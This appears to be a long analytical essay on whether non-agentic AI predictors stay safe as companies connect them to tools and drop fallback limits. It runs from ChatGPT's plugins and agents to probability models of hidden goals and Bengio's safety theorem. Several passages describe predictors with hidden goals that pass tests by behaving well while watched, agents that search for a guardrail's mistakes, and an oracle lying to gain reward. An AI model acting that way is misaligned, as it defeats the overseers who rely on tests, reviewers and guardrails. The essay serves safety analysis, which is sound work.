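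Other critics argue that a system cannot learn what causes what just by observing, because two things can occur together without either causing the other. This is a problem for a system that sees only passive observations, but a predictor's training data would include records of experiments that people have run. Bengio said it could also learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next.

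### What an economy might gain from agents

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate the economic advantage by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never fully replaces a worker or a researcher. In Agent World, AI can do people's jobs without supervision, and companies can make as many copies of it as their computers can run.

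In the model, new ideas drive growth, and more researchers produce more ideas, with diminishing returns. Tool World can't grow its research workforce faster than its population, while Agent World can add researchers by adding computers. Sytsma ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew faster by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs, all of which had agents that were inefficient and short of computing power.

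In Sytsma's key findings, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's by 2045, although other passages give figures between three and nearly four. Much of this gap seems to come from a few extreme runs in which Agent World's economy grew to be several orders of magnitude larger, which pulled up the average. A steady lead of 3.8 percentage points in annual growth would make its economy only about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and a lead of 2.6 points about 1.7 times.

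The model cannot settle whether agents outperform tools, because it assumes most of the answer. Sytsma says the result is unsurprising, since the model defines Tool World as limited by population growth and Agent World as free of that limit. The model also assumes that agents have already been made safe, and it omits the costs of the transition. Sytsma describes the figures as an upper bound, not a forecast.

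The figures are probably too high for a no-actuator rule, because Tool World contains only narrow, specialised systems, while LawZero wants its Predictor to answer questions in every field and suggest hypotheses. An economy with such a predictor would have more capable AI than Tool World, even if a person had to act on every answer. The model still gives a rough measure of the temptation to connect a predictor to tools. A company that does so keeps most of the profit, while other people bear much of the risk.

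### How ChatGPT got its tools

OpenAI never promised to keep ChatGPT disconnected from actuators, and it trained ChatGPT as an assistant, not a predictor. ChatGPT's history therefore shows how strong the demand for such connections is, but not how a company treats its own safety rule.

ChatGPT could only write text when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Its only source of information was its training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023).

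In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI introduced plugins that connected it to outside software. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, users had been asking for them since the launch, and many developers were already trying similar ideas. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could fetch web pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI said "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some of the risks. A second plugin let ChatGPT run code, but the code could not reach the internet. OpenAI called this limit "the right initial tradeoff", which suggests that it expected to loosen it.

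Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable and other companies offered plugins that let ChatGPT take "safe, constrained actions" when a user explicitly asked for them. OpenAI's examples included booking flights and ordering food. ChatGPT could therefore place orders through these plugins, even though OpenAI's own browser could not fill in a form.

Before the launch, OpenAI asked testers to look for dangers. They found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions, and carry out prompt injection, in which text from an outside source gives the model instructions. OpenAI used these findings to restrict risky behaviour and decided to release the plugins gradually. Its announcement did not specify an error rate that would have stopped the release.

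Within about a week, a developer who didn't wait for OpenAI published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop and let it search the web and write files to pursue a goal. A company that sells a model's answers to programmers can't by itself keep the model disconnected from tools, because its customers can connect them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It could operate a web browser and other software, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* lists booking trips and updating spreadsheets among its uses. Users could pause or stop it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had trained the agent to ask permission before doing anything with real-world consequences, such as buying something, and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking "for now". AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* adds that OpenAI had trained it to resist prompt injection and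 switched off its memory at launch.

These safeguards differ in kind from the limit on the 2023 browser. The browser's code could not submit a form, whatever the model wrote, so the limit would have held even against a model with a hidden goal. Training an agent to ask permission protects users only if the training works. Such training helps against ordinary mistakes, but a fallback limit should not depend on the model behaving well.

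By then OpenAI treated internet access as a normal part of the product. When it tested how often the agent made up facts, it compared the agent with an older model that could also browse, because the agent could always go online.

The agent also offered a new way to make money. Ynetnews' *Your own AI personal assistant?* points out that OpenAI could take a cut of the purchases an agent makes, although the reviewer found that the agent still often gave advice instead of doing the task. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* argues that an agent becomes more useful as it sees more personal data, so companies will be tempted to weaken the controls on what it sees.

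In July 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers material from a user's apps and files to produce documents and presentations. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) reports that the agent launched with the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI had first previewed so that the US government could review security concerns.

Dots followed on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents", and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists tasks such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems. Fortune reported in December that dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and that OpenAI had opened them to $20-a-month subscribers.

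According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, and users decide what it may do on its own and can write custom rules. A separate check runs before a dot acts. The custom rules may protect less than they appear to, since the rules Claude Code users wrote were often too broad to stop much.

In 2023 the browser could not submit a form. In 2025 the agent could do so after asking, and in 2026 a dot can do so without asking if its owner allows it. OpenAI tested its products and added safeguards during this time, so some of this relaxation may be justified for the risks of mistakes and scams. Outsiders can't tell how much, because the company has not published the failure rate above which it would have kept the earlier limit.

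Competition makes it harder to take tools away from a model once it has them. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had been out for only a few weeks, and Meta said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. OpenAI held back the newer model and later cut off live internet access during frontier training, but it still gave its existing model more ways to act.

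### Control systems that were supposed to be separate

Waterworks, power stations and pipelines have long had a similar rule. Industrial control systems run their pumps, valves and switches. Engineers meant to keep these systems separate from the office network, which staff use for email and the web, so that an intruder who broke into an office computer could not reach the pumps.

In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who directed the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, told a House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, the department had never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. The two networks had 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

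If the department had picked only 200 companies at random and found no separate network, it could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of companies had one. The actual companies were not a random sample, and those that had already noticed problems may have been more likely to ask for help. McGurk's figures also count connections, not attacks. Even so, such a consistent result suggests that separation was uncommon.

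Each connection usually has an ordinary purpose. Managers want live production figures, for example, and suppliers want to repair equipment without sending an engineer. These are the small, sensible savings in Rasmussen's model, and they can end the separation without anyone proposing to abandon it.

The same thing could happen at the water company. Its chemists would probably use the predictor on office computers. If the company then let those computers read data from the pumps, and a supplier set up the link to work in both directions, the predictor's software would have a path to the pumps. A company can therefore break a no-actuator rule without anyone deciding to, and it may not realize this if it never checks for connections.

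### LawZero's plan for an agent

Even LawZero, a non-profit that warns about agents, does not rule out connecting a predictor to tools. Bengio and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that any agency the system needs should come from the scaffold, which may also call other tools. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives searching as an example and describes agentic extensions as a direction of its current research.

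Putting the tool calls in separate code lets people see its goal and the tools it can use, which they can't do when goals are hidden in a neural network. But the calls still depend on the Predictor's answers, so the code is an actuator. If the Predictor gave dishonest probabilities, the code would carry out the wrong action even if it worked as intended.

In his interview, Bengio said he had put too much emphasis on non-agentic predictors in his presentations, when "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". LawZero plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for existing agents and then to build an agentic Scientist AI. This supports Gwern's economic argument, since LawZero faces demand for agents even without a product to sell. Bengio said LawZero could not afford to train a full-scale version itself, so it has to persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for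 one.

The agent would work by asking the Predictor about possible actions. For each action *a*, the system would estimate

P(the user's goal and the safety goal are both achieved | *a*)

and use these estimates to choose what to do. The Predictor would still only answer questions about probabilities, and the goals would be ones that people had written down.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reminded Bengio that critics had once objected to the plan because an oracle would be so easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now treats that ease as an advantage and says the agent can keep the Predictor's safety properties.

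The main difficulty is that a search for the best action is also a search for the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 10,000. A person who tries ten dangerous plans will almost certainly get none through, but an agent that tries a million will get about 100 through. Bengio agrees that no guardrail can withstand a capable agent that someone has trained separately to get past it.

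Bengio's answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together as a single neural network. The network would estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would keep the agent out of areas where the guardrail is unreliable. He says the mathematics behind the Predictor can be extended to the agent, making it extremely unlikely to achieve any harmful goal that is too hard for a randomly initialised network to reach by luck. However, the July paper does not cover agents built on the Predictor, so this claim currently has much less published support than the one about the Predictor.

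Critics can still object that a network's uncertainty estimates may miss some of its errors, and that an agent would exploit the errors the network makes with high confidence. Bengio says the guarantee does not formally need these estimates, but without them it rests entirely on the training. Wiblin also asked whether such a system would be clumsy at practical tasks such as using a web page, which earlier models did poorly despite their knowledge. Bengio thinks it would learn these skills from records of other agents' actions. If he is wrong, customers may prefer ordinary agents, and the safer design would make little difference.

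Another objection applies even if LawZero never builds an agent. The best answer to an ambitious question, such as how to cure a type of cancer, might be a plan that includes building an agent. A predictor could honestly give that answer, and only its readers could decide not to follow it.

LawZero's design never included a no-actuator rule, so LawZero is not breaking a promise. But an agentic Scientist AI would have actuators from the start, so anyone relying on such a rule as a fallback would lose it just as the system became able to do the most harm.

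### Predictors that still only advise

Some predictors, such as weather models, have informed people's decisions for decades without becoming agents. Bengio often compares his Predictor to a climate model, whose output is the same whether or not people use it foolishly.

Weather models would be poor evidence that a rule against connecting predictors to actuators can last, because no such rule applies to them. They cannot control the weather because nobody has a machine that could do it. Where a forecast can usefully control something, people have connected it. Some garden sprinklers skip a watering when rain is forecast, and energy traders' software buys and sells power as wind forecasts change. Weather models are safe because they simulate the atmosphere and have no goals.

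AlphaFold has stayed advisory for a similar reason. Somebody has to make and test each molecule, which takes far longer than reading the prediction. As laboratories automate that work, connecting AlphaFold to their equipment will become more attractive.

Medicine offers better evidence that rules can matter. A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A company that lets its software act alone loses the exemption, so it has a financial reason to keep the doctor involved.

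That law raises the cost of connecting a predictor but does not forbid it, and some companies have decided to pay. For example, people with type 1 diabetes can wear a sensor that measures their blood sugar and a pump that supplies insulin. In 2018 US regulators approved Basal-IQ, software that forecasts blood sugar 30 minutes ahead and pauses the pump if the forecast is too low. In a trial with 103 people, it had reduced the time they spent with low blood sugar by 31 per cent. Basal-IQ could only hold insulin back, but the next version, Control-IQ, could also give more. Regulators approved it in 2019 after a six-month trial with 168 people.

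This relaxation was justified because the evidence came first and the pump gained one power at a time. The approach worked because a bad forecast shows up in the patient's blood sugar within hours and the software can do only a few things. A similar trial would reveal much less about a general predictor with a hidden goal.

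## How certain must non-agency be when the other limits weaken?

A company that drops a fallback limit needs to be surer that its predictor has no goals, and simple arithmetic shows how much surer. Let *p* be the chance that the predictor has hidden goals, and *f* the chance that every fallback limit fails if it does. Then

chance of harm = *p* × *f*

A company can't work out *f* from its records of ordinary errors, because a chemist who catches nearly every honest mistake may still miss an answer designed to get past her. The formula pessimistically assumes that a predictor with hidden goals will cause harm as soon as nothing stops it, and it leaves out misuse and honest mistakes.

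Once a company has decided what chance of harm it will tolerate, it can turn the formula around:

highest acceptable *p* = tolerated chance of harm ÷ *f*

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the water company will tolerate a one-in-a-million chance that hidden goals cause a disaster. It relies on an output limit, human review and a no-actuator rule. Each would fail one time in ten against a predictor with hidden goals, and the failures are independent, so one failure does not make another more likely. These figures are illustrative. The only measured figure in the table is the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, which stands in for human review that has decayed.

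| State of the limits | Chance that all fail (*f*) | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|
| All three work | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Review catches only 13.6% | 0.1 × 0.864 × 0.1 = 0.00864 | About 1.2 in 10,000 |
| Review catches only 13.6%, and the predictor controls the pump | 0.1 × 0.864 × 1 = 0.0864 | About 1.2 in 100,000 |
| No limits | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The company needs to be 99.9 per cent sure that the predictor has no goals when three limits are working, and 99.9999 per cent sure when none are. Evidence that was good enough at launch can therefore become a thousand times too weak if the limits stop working, even though the predictor is the same and no one has found fault with the evidence.

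The decayed review hardly helps. If the company abolished review and connected the pump, *p* would have to be 1 in 100,000 instead of 1.2 in 100,000. Even the 13.6 per cent may be too high, because the testers saw clearly dangerous commands, and a predictor with hidden goals could choose answers that look harmless.

Some safety cases for AI give the system no credit for having good goals. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) distinguishes arguments from inability (the system cannot do serious harm), control (safeguards would stop it) and alignment (its goals are good). It agrees with earlier work that assumed the AI was misaligned and did not argue from alignment. That assumption sets *p* to 1 in the formula, so *f* has to be one in a million. Three independent limits would achieve this if each failed only one time in 100, instead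 of one in ten, but the calculation would then depend completely on the limits being independent.

### One decision that removes every limit

Safety cases for AI often assume this independence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a "barrier argument", which relies on several independent safeguards, such as human review when automated filters fail. At the water company, the decision to dose automatically at night would weaken all the safeguards at once.

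Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one such decision removes all three limits, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. Then

*f* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

and *p* can be no higher than about 2 in 100,000. That is some 50 times stricter than with independent limits.

The business decision now accounts for 98 per cent of *f*, so making the limits more reliable barely changes the acceptable *p*. Even if the company made each limit ten times as reliable, the acceptable *p* would still round to 2 in 100,000. A fourth limit would not help either if the same decision removed it. But if the company cut the chance of the decision from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the acceptable *p* would rise to about 1.7 in 10,000. In this example, a rule about who may approve automatic dosing would help far more than a stricter cap on answers.

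The predictor's own skill can also link the failures. Suppose one in ten predictors with hidden goals can beat all three limits, and the rest can beat none. Each limit still fails one time in ten, so a company that tested the limits separately would get the same results as before. But all three now fail together one time in ten, so *p* has to be 1 in 100,000.

### How the requirement changes over time

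*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from early development until they retire the system. For a predictor, one reason to do so is that *f* grows as limits disappear.

Suppose the company loses each limit at a rate of 0.2 a year, so that a limit lasts five years on average, and never restores one. After *t* years a given limit is still in place with probability e^(−0.2*t*), and a limit that is in place works nine times in ten. If the losses are independent,

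*f* = (1 − 0.9e^(−0.2*t*))³

| Years since launch | *f* | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 5.5 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 1.6 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 3.3 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.5 in 1,000,000 |

The requirement becomes 18 times stricter in the first year, even though the chance that all three limits are gone by then is only 0.6 per cent. Most of the increase comes from losing just one or two limits, because the limits multiply each other's effect. A company that checked every year and restored any lost limits would never need *p* to be below about 5.5 in 100,000.

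Nobody has measured how quickly companies drop limits of this kind. Some limits in AI products disappeared faster than one in five years. OpenAI reviewed its customers' applications for about two years, and scientists got around AlphaFold 3's daily cap after six months. But those limits weren't meant to contain a system with hidden goals, and some safeguards in other industries have lasted. Europe's airlines, for example, still fly with two pilots. It is probably too optimistic to assume that the company loses each limit independently, since the same customers and the same budget put pressure on all of them.

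### Why the limits may be weakest when they are needed

So far *p* and *f* have been separate numbers, but a company's opinion about *p* affects how it treats its limits. People who are convinced that a predictor has no goals will see little reason to pay for reviewers. Dropping the reviewers does no harm of the kind the formula covers if these people are right, but if they are wrong, they have removed the limits from a predictor with hidden goals.

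The political scientist Scott Sagan described a similar problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about security at nuclear sites. Extra guards can make a site less safe if managers feel protected enough to take more risks, or if each guard assumes that another will notice an intruder. People in Sagan's case rely too much on the backup, whereas with a predictor they may neglect the backup because they rely too much on the main argument.

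A company could fall into this while following its evidence. Suppose it agrees to drop all three limits for any predictor that passes a set of tests. Every predictor without goals passes, but so do 80 per cent of those with hidden goals, because they behave well while people are watching. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the chance of hidden goals by only about a fifth:

*p* after a pass ≈ 0.8 × *p* before

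Dropping the limits raises *f* from 0.001 to 1. The chance of harm from a predictor that has passed is therefore about 800 times what it was before the test, although every step looked reasonable.

On paper, relaxing the limits is justified only when the evidence lowers *p* by at least as large a factor as the relaxation raises *f*. To drop three limits that together stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, the company would need a test that no more than about one in 1,000 predictors with hidden goals could pass. With such a test, the policy would be a good one, because the limits would stay on nearly all the predictors that needed them. There is no evidence that any existing test is that good at catching a system that is trying to pass.

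The dependence may be weaker in practice. Companies also drop limits to save money or please customers, which are reasons unrelated to whether the predictor has goals. Limits imposed by a regulator may stay in place however much the company trusts its product. But a company that wants to save money also has a reason to believe its predictor is safe, so its financial motives are hard to separate from its confidence in the predictor.

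### When a second leg adds confidence

Software engineers have studied the same problem with ordinary safety systems. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a mathematical model of a safety case with two legs, both supporting the claim that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 times it has to act. For one leg, engineers run thousands of test cases without a failure. For the other, they prove that the program matches its specification, the document that sets out what it should do.

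The tests are unreliable if the checking procedure misses failures, as is the proof if the specification is wrong. An engineer might well make both mistakes because of the same misunderstanding.

With one set of assumptions, each leg alone left a 12 per cent chance that the claim was false, and the two together left 4.5 per cent. Independent legs would have left only about 1.4 per cent. With another set, the proof alone left 12 per cent, the tests alone left 7.4 per cent, and the two together left 6.2 per cent. In that case, adding a formal proof to the tests would have reduced the engineers' doubt by only about a sixth.

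Varying how the doubts are linked shows that a checking procedure's average reliability matters much less than whether it works when the specification is wrong. This is the most useful result for predictors, because a limit on a predictor is likewise useful only if it works when non-agency is false. With a 20 per cent chance that the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.022 per cent if the checking procedure is right in all of those cases and 9.8 per cent, over 400 times as much, if it is wrong in all of them. The procedure could be right 80 per cent of the time overall in both versions.

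Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can lower confidence. In one example, engineers began 99.6 per cent confident in the claim, ran 17,921 tests without a failure and ended up 66.8 per cent confident. Their confidence fell because a long run of perfect results can mean either that the system is very reliable or that the checking procedure is broken, and the chance of a broken procedure rose from under 1 per cent to about 47 per cent. The numbers came from a computer search for surprising cases, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would behave this way.

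If the water company's chemists approve 10,000 answers in a row, the predictor may be excellent, or the chemists may have stopped reading the answers. The company could find out which by adding some answers it knows are wrong and seeing whether the chemists reject them.

More recent methods try to turn this into rules for assessors. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply the doubts when two legs of an argument are independent. If testing leaves 5 per cent doubt and another kind of analysis leaves 10 per cent, the combination leaves 0.5 per cent, or 99.5 per cent confidence. When the legs may overlap heavily, the cautious choice is to claim only the confidence of the stronger leg, here 95 per cent.

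Combining the legs also requires confidence that they are diverse enough. If the assessor is only 90 per cent sure of that, the method multiplies the combined confidence of 99.5 per cent by 0.9 and gets about 89.5 per cent, which is less than the better leg gives alone. This is harsh, since the better leg still has some value if the two turn out to be linked. Counting it at 95 per cent in those cases would give about 99 per cent overall. For a tolerated risk of one in a million, though, either result leaves thousands of times too much doubt.

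Bloomfield and Rushby's method requires both legs to be sound before the conclusion follows, and the extra leg then raises confidence in it. They also disagree with people who treat two legs as a simple "or", where either one is enough. Under their rule, the water company would lose its safety case on the day it connected the pump, whereas the "or" version would let it carry on with non-agency alone.

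Some engineers distrust all such numbers because they look more precise than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby think careful estimates can still improve a decision, but they accept that this can happen and give the example of Challenger, where managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious concerns that no number captured. For a predictor, the exact values of *p* and *f* are guesswork, but the comparison between them is more reliable. Even without knowing *p*, a company can see that losing two of three limits makes its old evidence about a hundred times too weak.

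### Arguments that may themselves be wrong

A company might try to make up for lost limits with a better argument for non-agency. A mathematical bound like LawZero's can in principle be as small as anyone likes, but it is only as reliable as the argument behind it.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they have calculated it on the condition that their argument is sound. The full chance is

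P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is only a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

An estimate of one in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions cover only the flaws that other scientists notice. About 1 to 2 per cent of doses given to hospital patients are wrong, even though staff try hard to get the simple sums right. Errors can also enter through the background theory or the model built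 on it, and checking the sums won't find those.

The same formula applies to non-agency. Suppose a proof puts the chance of hidden goals at one in a billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw. What matters next is how likely hidden goals are if the proof is flawed. If the answer is one in ten, then

*p* ≈ 0.1 × 0.001 = 1 in 10,000

The total risk is a tenth of the maximum the water company can accept when three limits are working, but a hundred times that maximum when none are. Tightening the one-in-a-billion bound would not help in the second case, because that term contributes almost nothing to the total.

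People can reasonably disagree about the one-in-ten figure. Someone who thinks that systems trained only to predict rarely acquire goals might put it at one in 1,000, and *p* would then be almost exactly one in a million. The company could then just barely do without limits, but the case would depend mostly on a general opinion about how goals arise in neural networks and only a little on the proof.

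One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that this is true for middling probabilities, but when an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, nearly every other possible answer is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nobody could ever show that anything is safe. Ord and colleagues suggest adding an independent argument, because both would have to be flawed before the company was back to guessing. The fallback limits are meant to provide that second argument.

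Physicists faced this problem when people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that the upper limit on the risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed, which nobody could put anywhere near 10⁻⁴⁰.

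Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the worst case for an expert who cannot say what happens if a claim is false. If the expert has doubt *x* that a system's chance of failure is below *y*, the overall chance of failure could be as high as

*x* + *y* − *xy*

An expert who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses can therefore guarantee only that it fails less than about once in 100. Lowering the claimed failure rate further changes almost nothing while the expert's doubt stays at 1 per cent. Guaranteeing less than one failure in a million uses this way would require the expert's doubt to be below one in a million too.

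Current safety cases for AI fall well short of that level of certainty. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a small fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, which they expected to be very hard to reach where the parts involved judgements about the future. By the same arithmetic, reducing doubt in the conclusion to one in a million would require reducing doubt in each part to about one in seven million. Barrett and colleagues note that several diverse arguments for the same claim might provide more confidence than a single argument.

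The builders of the Sizewell B nuclear power station resolved a similar difficulty. A simpler hardware system backed up the software in the station's main protection system. The original plan required the software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence showed it met this target. Bishop and colleagues describe how a review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for the hardware. Later tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

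Sizewell's engineers could rely less on the argument they doubted because they had a backup they could trust. A company that lets its limits erode relies more and more on non-agency, the claim it has least hope of testing to the level required.

### Safe because it is not capable enough

For now, another argument can carry much of the weight. A system that is too weak to cause a disaster is safe whatever its goals are. If *c* is the chance that the predictor is capable enough to do the harm, the formula becomes

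chance of harm = *p* × *f* × *c*

With *c* at one in 1,000, the water company could drop every limit and still accept a one-in-1,000 chance *p* of hidden goals. If *c* rose to one in ten in the next version, the acceptable *p* would fall to one in 100,000.

Something like this has happened with Anthropic's models, which are agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. If a model did have pervasive misalignment, the report says, the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. In terms of the formula, the report relies mainly on *p* and *c* being small, because its estimate of *f* is not reassuring.

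METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

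Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. If their review is right, a safety case with several arguments in practice relied mostly on one, and Anthropic weakens that argument every time it releases a better model.

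There are signs that this is already happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on much more private data and looked at the danger that AI could speed up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The post adds that the models now score too well on the company's best task-based tests of research ability for those tests to measure further progress.

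Anthropic acknowledges limitations in its argument, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Barrett and colleagues likewise expect arguments from inability to work only for less capable systems. The AI researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and says it is hard to state confidently how high the risk of losing control could be, even over months.

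A predictor's developer could make the same argument for early versions and would probably be right. It might even be the best reason to relax a limit, since people can test a system's abilities more easily than its goals, provided it isn't hiding those abilities. But customers pay for a predictor because it is capable. If the water company drops its limits while the predictor is weak, it will need to restore them when it buys a stronger version.

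## Does the case for non-agency itself depend on the limits?

The formula *p* × *f* assumes that training fixes *p*, the chance of hidden goals, before anyone uses the predictor. On that assumption, a company that drops a limit raises *f* but not *p*. But the most detailed argument for a small *p* is the safety theorem that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026, and some of its assumptions are about how people use the predictor. Others are about training practices that a company under commercial pressure may want to change.

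### The theorem

A neural network starts with random settings, and training adjusts them to reduce its loss, a score for how far its answers are from the target. The target for LawZero's Predictor is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing the training data. A random network is harmless because it has learned nothing, and a perfectly trained one would be honest. The worry is that some of the imperfect networks in between might underestimate harm in just the way that would allow a disaster.

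The theorem sorts networks into narrow bands with about the same loss, and then gives a limit:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the settings are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten million.

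The proof takes only a few lines because it just adds up the bands. It is harder to show that both factors are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They also say that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. For a very accurate predictor, the comparison group is random networks that are just as accurate by luck, and these are far too rare to collect and count. Researchers could still search for dangerous predictors among trained networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the search could not confirm the claim.

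### Training that ignores consequences

The main reason to expect a small C_bad is consequence invariance. Training has this property if it never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never favours one effect over another.

The rule forbids rewarding a system even for the accuracy of its future forecasts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an oracle rewarded indefinitely for accurate forecasts could increase its reward by lying now. It might trick people into giving it more computing power, or into killing each other, since a world without people would be easier to predict. Scientist AI would learn only to explain past data. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, adds that training must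 not reward effects the system only anticipates, because a capable system could work out in advance which false answers would earn reward.

Such rewards matter because they could make a complicated harmful plan much easier to find. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, so someone guessing at random would need about five billion tries on average. If each dial clicked when it reached the right digit, 100 tries would be enough. Training that rewards a predictor for its effects could similarly give feedback on each part of a plan.

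Bengio and colleagues also define the property formally, as a requirement that training work the same way if futures that were equally likely to begin with are swapped. In one of their examples, a marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, and forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A predictor trying to get the marker to +10 would forecast "right" whenever the marker was below 10 and "left" whenever it was above. A predictor that treats left and right alike cannot do this, because any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. It could still hold the marker at zero, since swapping left and right doesn't change that goal.

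The paper requires this symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor it produces, because a half-trained predictor makes lopsided mistakes. An inspector would struggle to tell from a predictor's answers whether its training had this symmetry, and would need to see how the company trained it.

### Where deployment enters

People use "dangerous" loosely, but the theorem gives it an exact meaning that depends on use. A predictor is dangerous if answering questions behind its guardrail raises the risk of a designated harm *H* by more than a set budget, compared with never answering at all:

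excess risk = logit P(*H* | guarded answers) − logit P(*H* | no answers)

The guardrail makes a similar comparison for a single answer, but this comparison covers the whole period of use. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the water company sets the budget at 0.69, which allows the odds of a mass poisoning to double. This figure and the others are invented.

| How the company works | Risk with answers | Risk without answers | Excess risk | Dangerous? |
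|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chemist sets each dose | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.41 | No |
| The predictor controls the pump | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.10 | Yes |
| The same, after the chemists have left | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0 | No |

The network is identical in all three rows. It becomes dangerous in the second row because the company connected it to a pump. The theorem still holds after that change, but more predictors now count as dangerous, so R_shell may be larger. An estimate of R_shell made when chemists set the doses would no longer apply.

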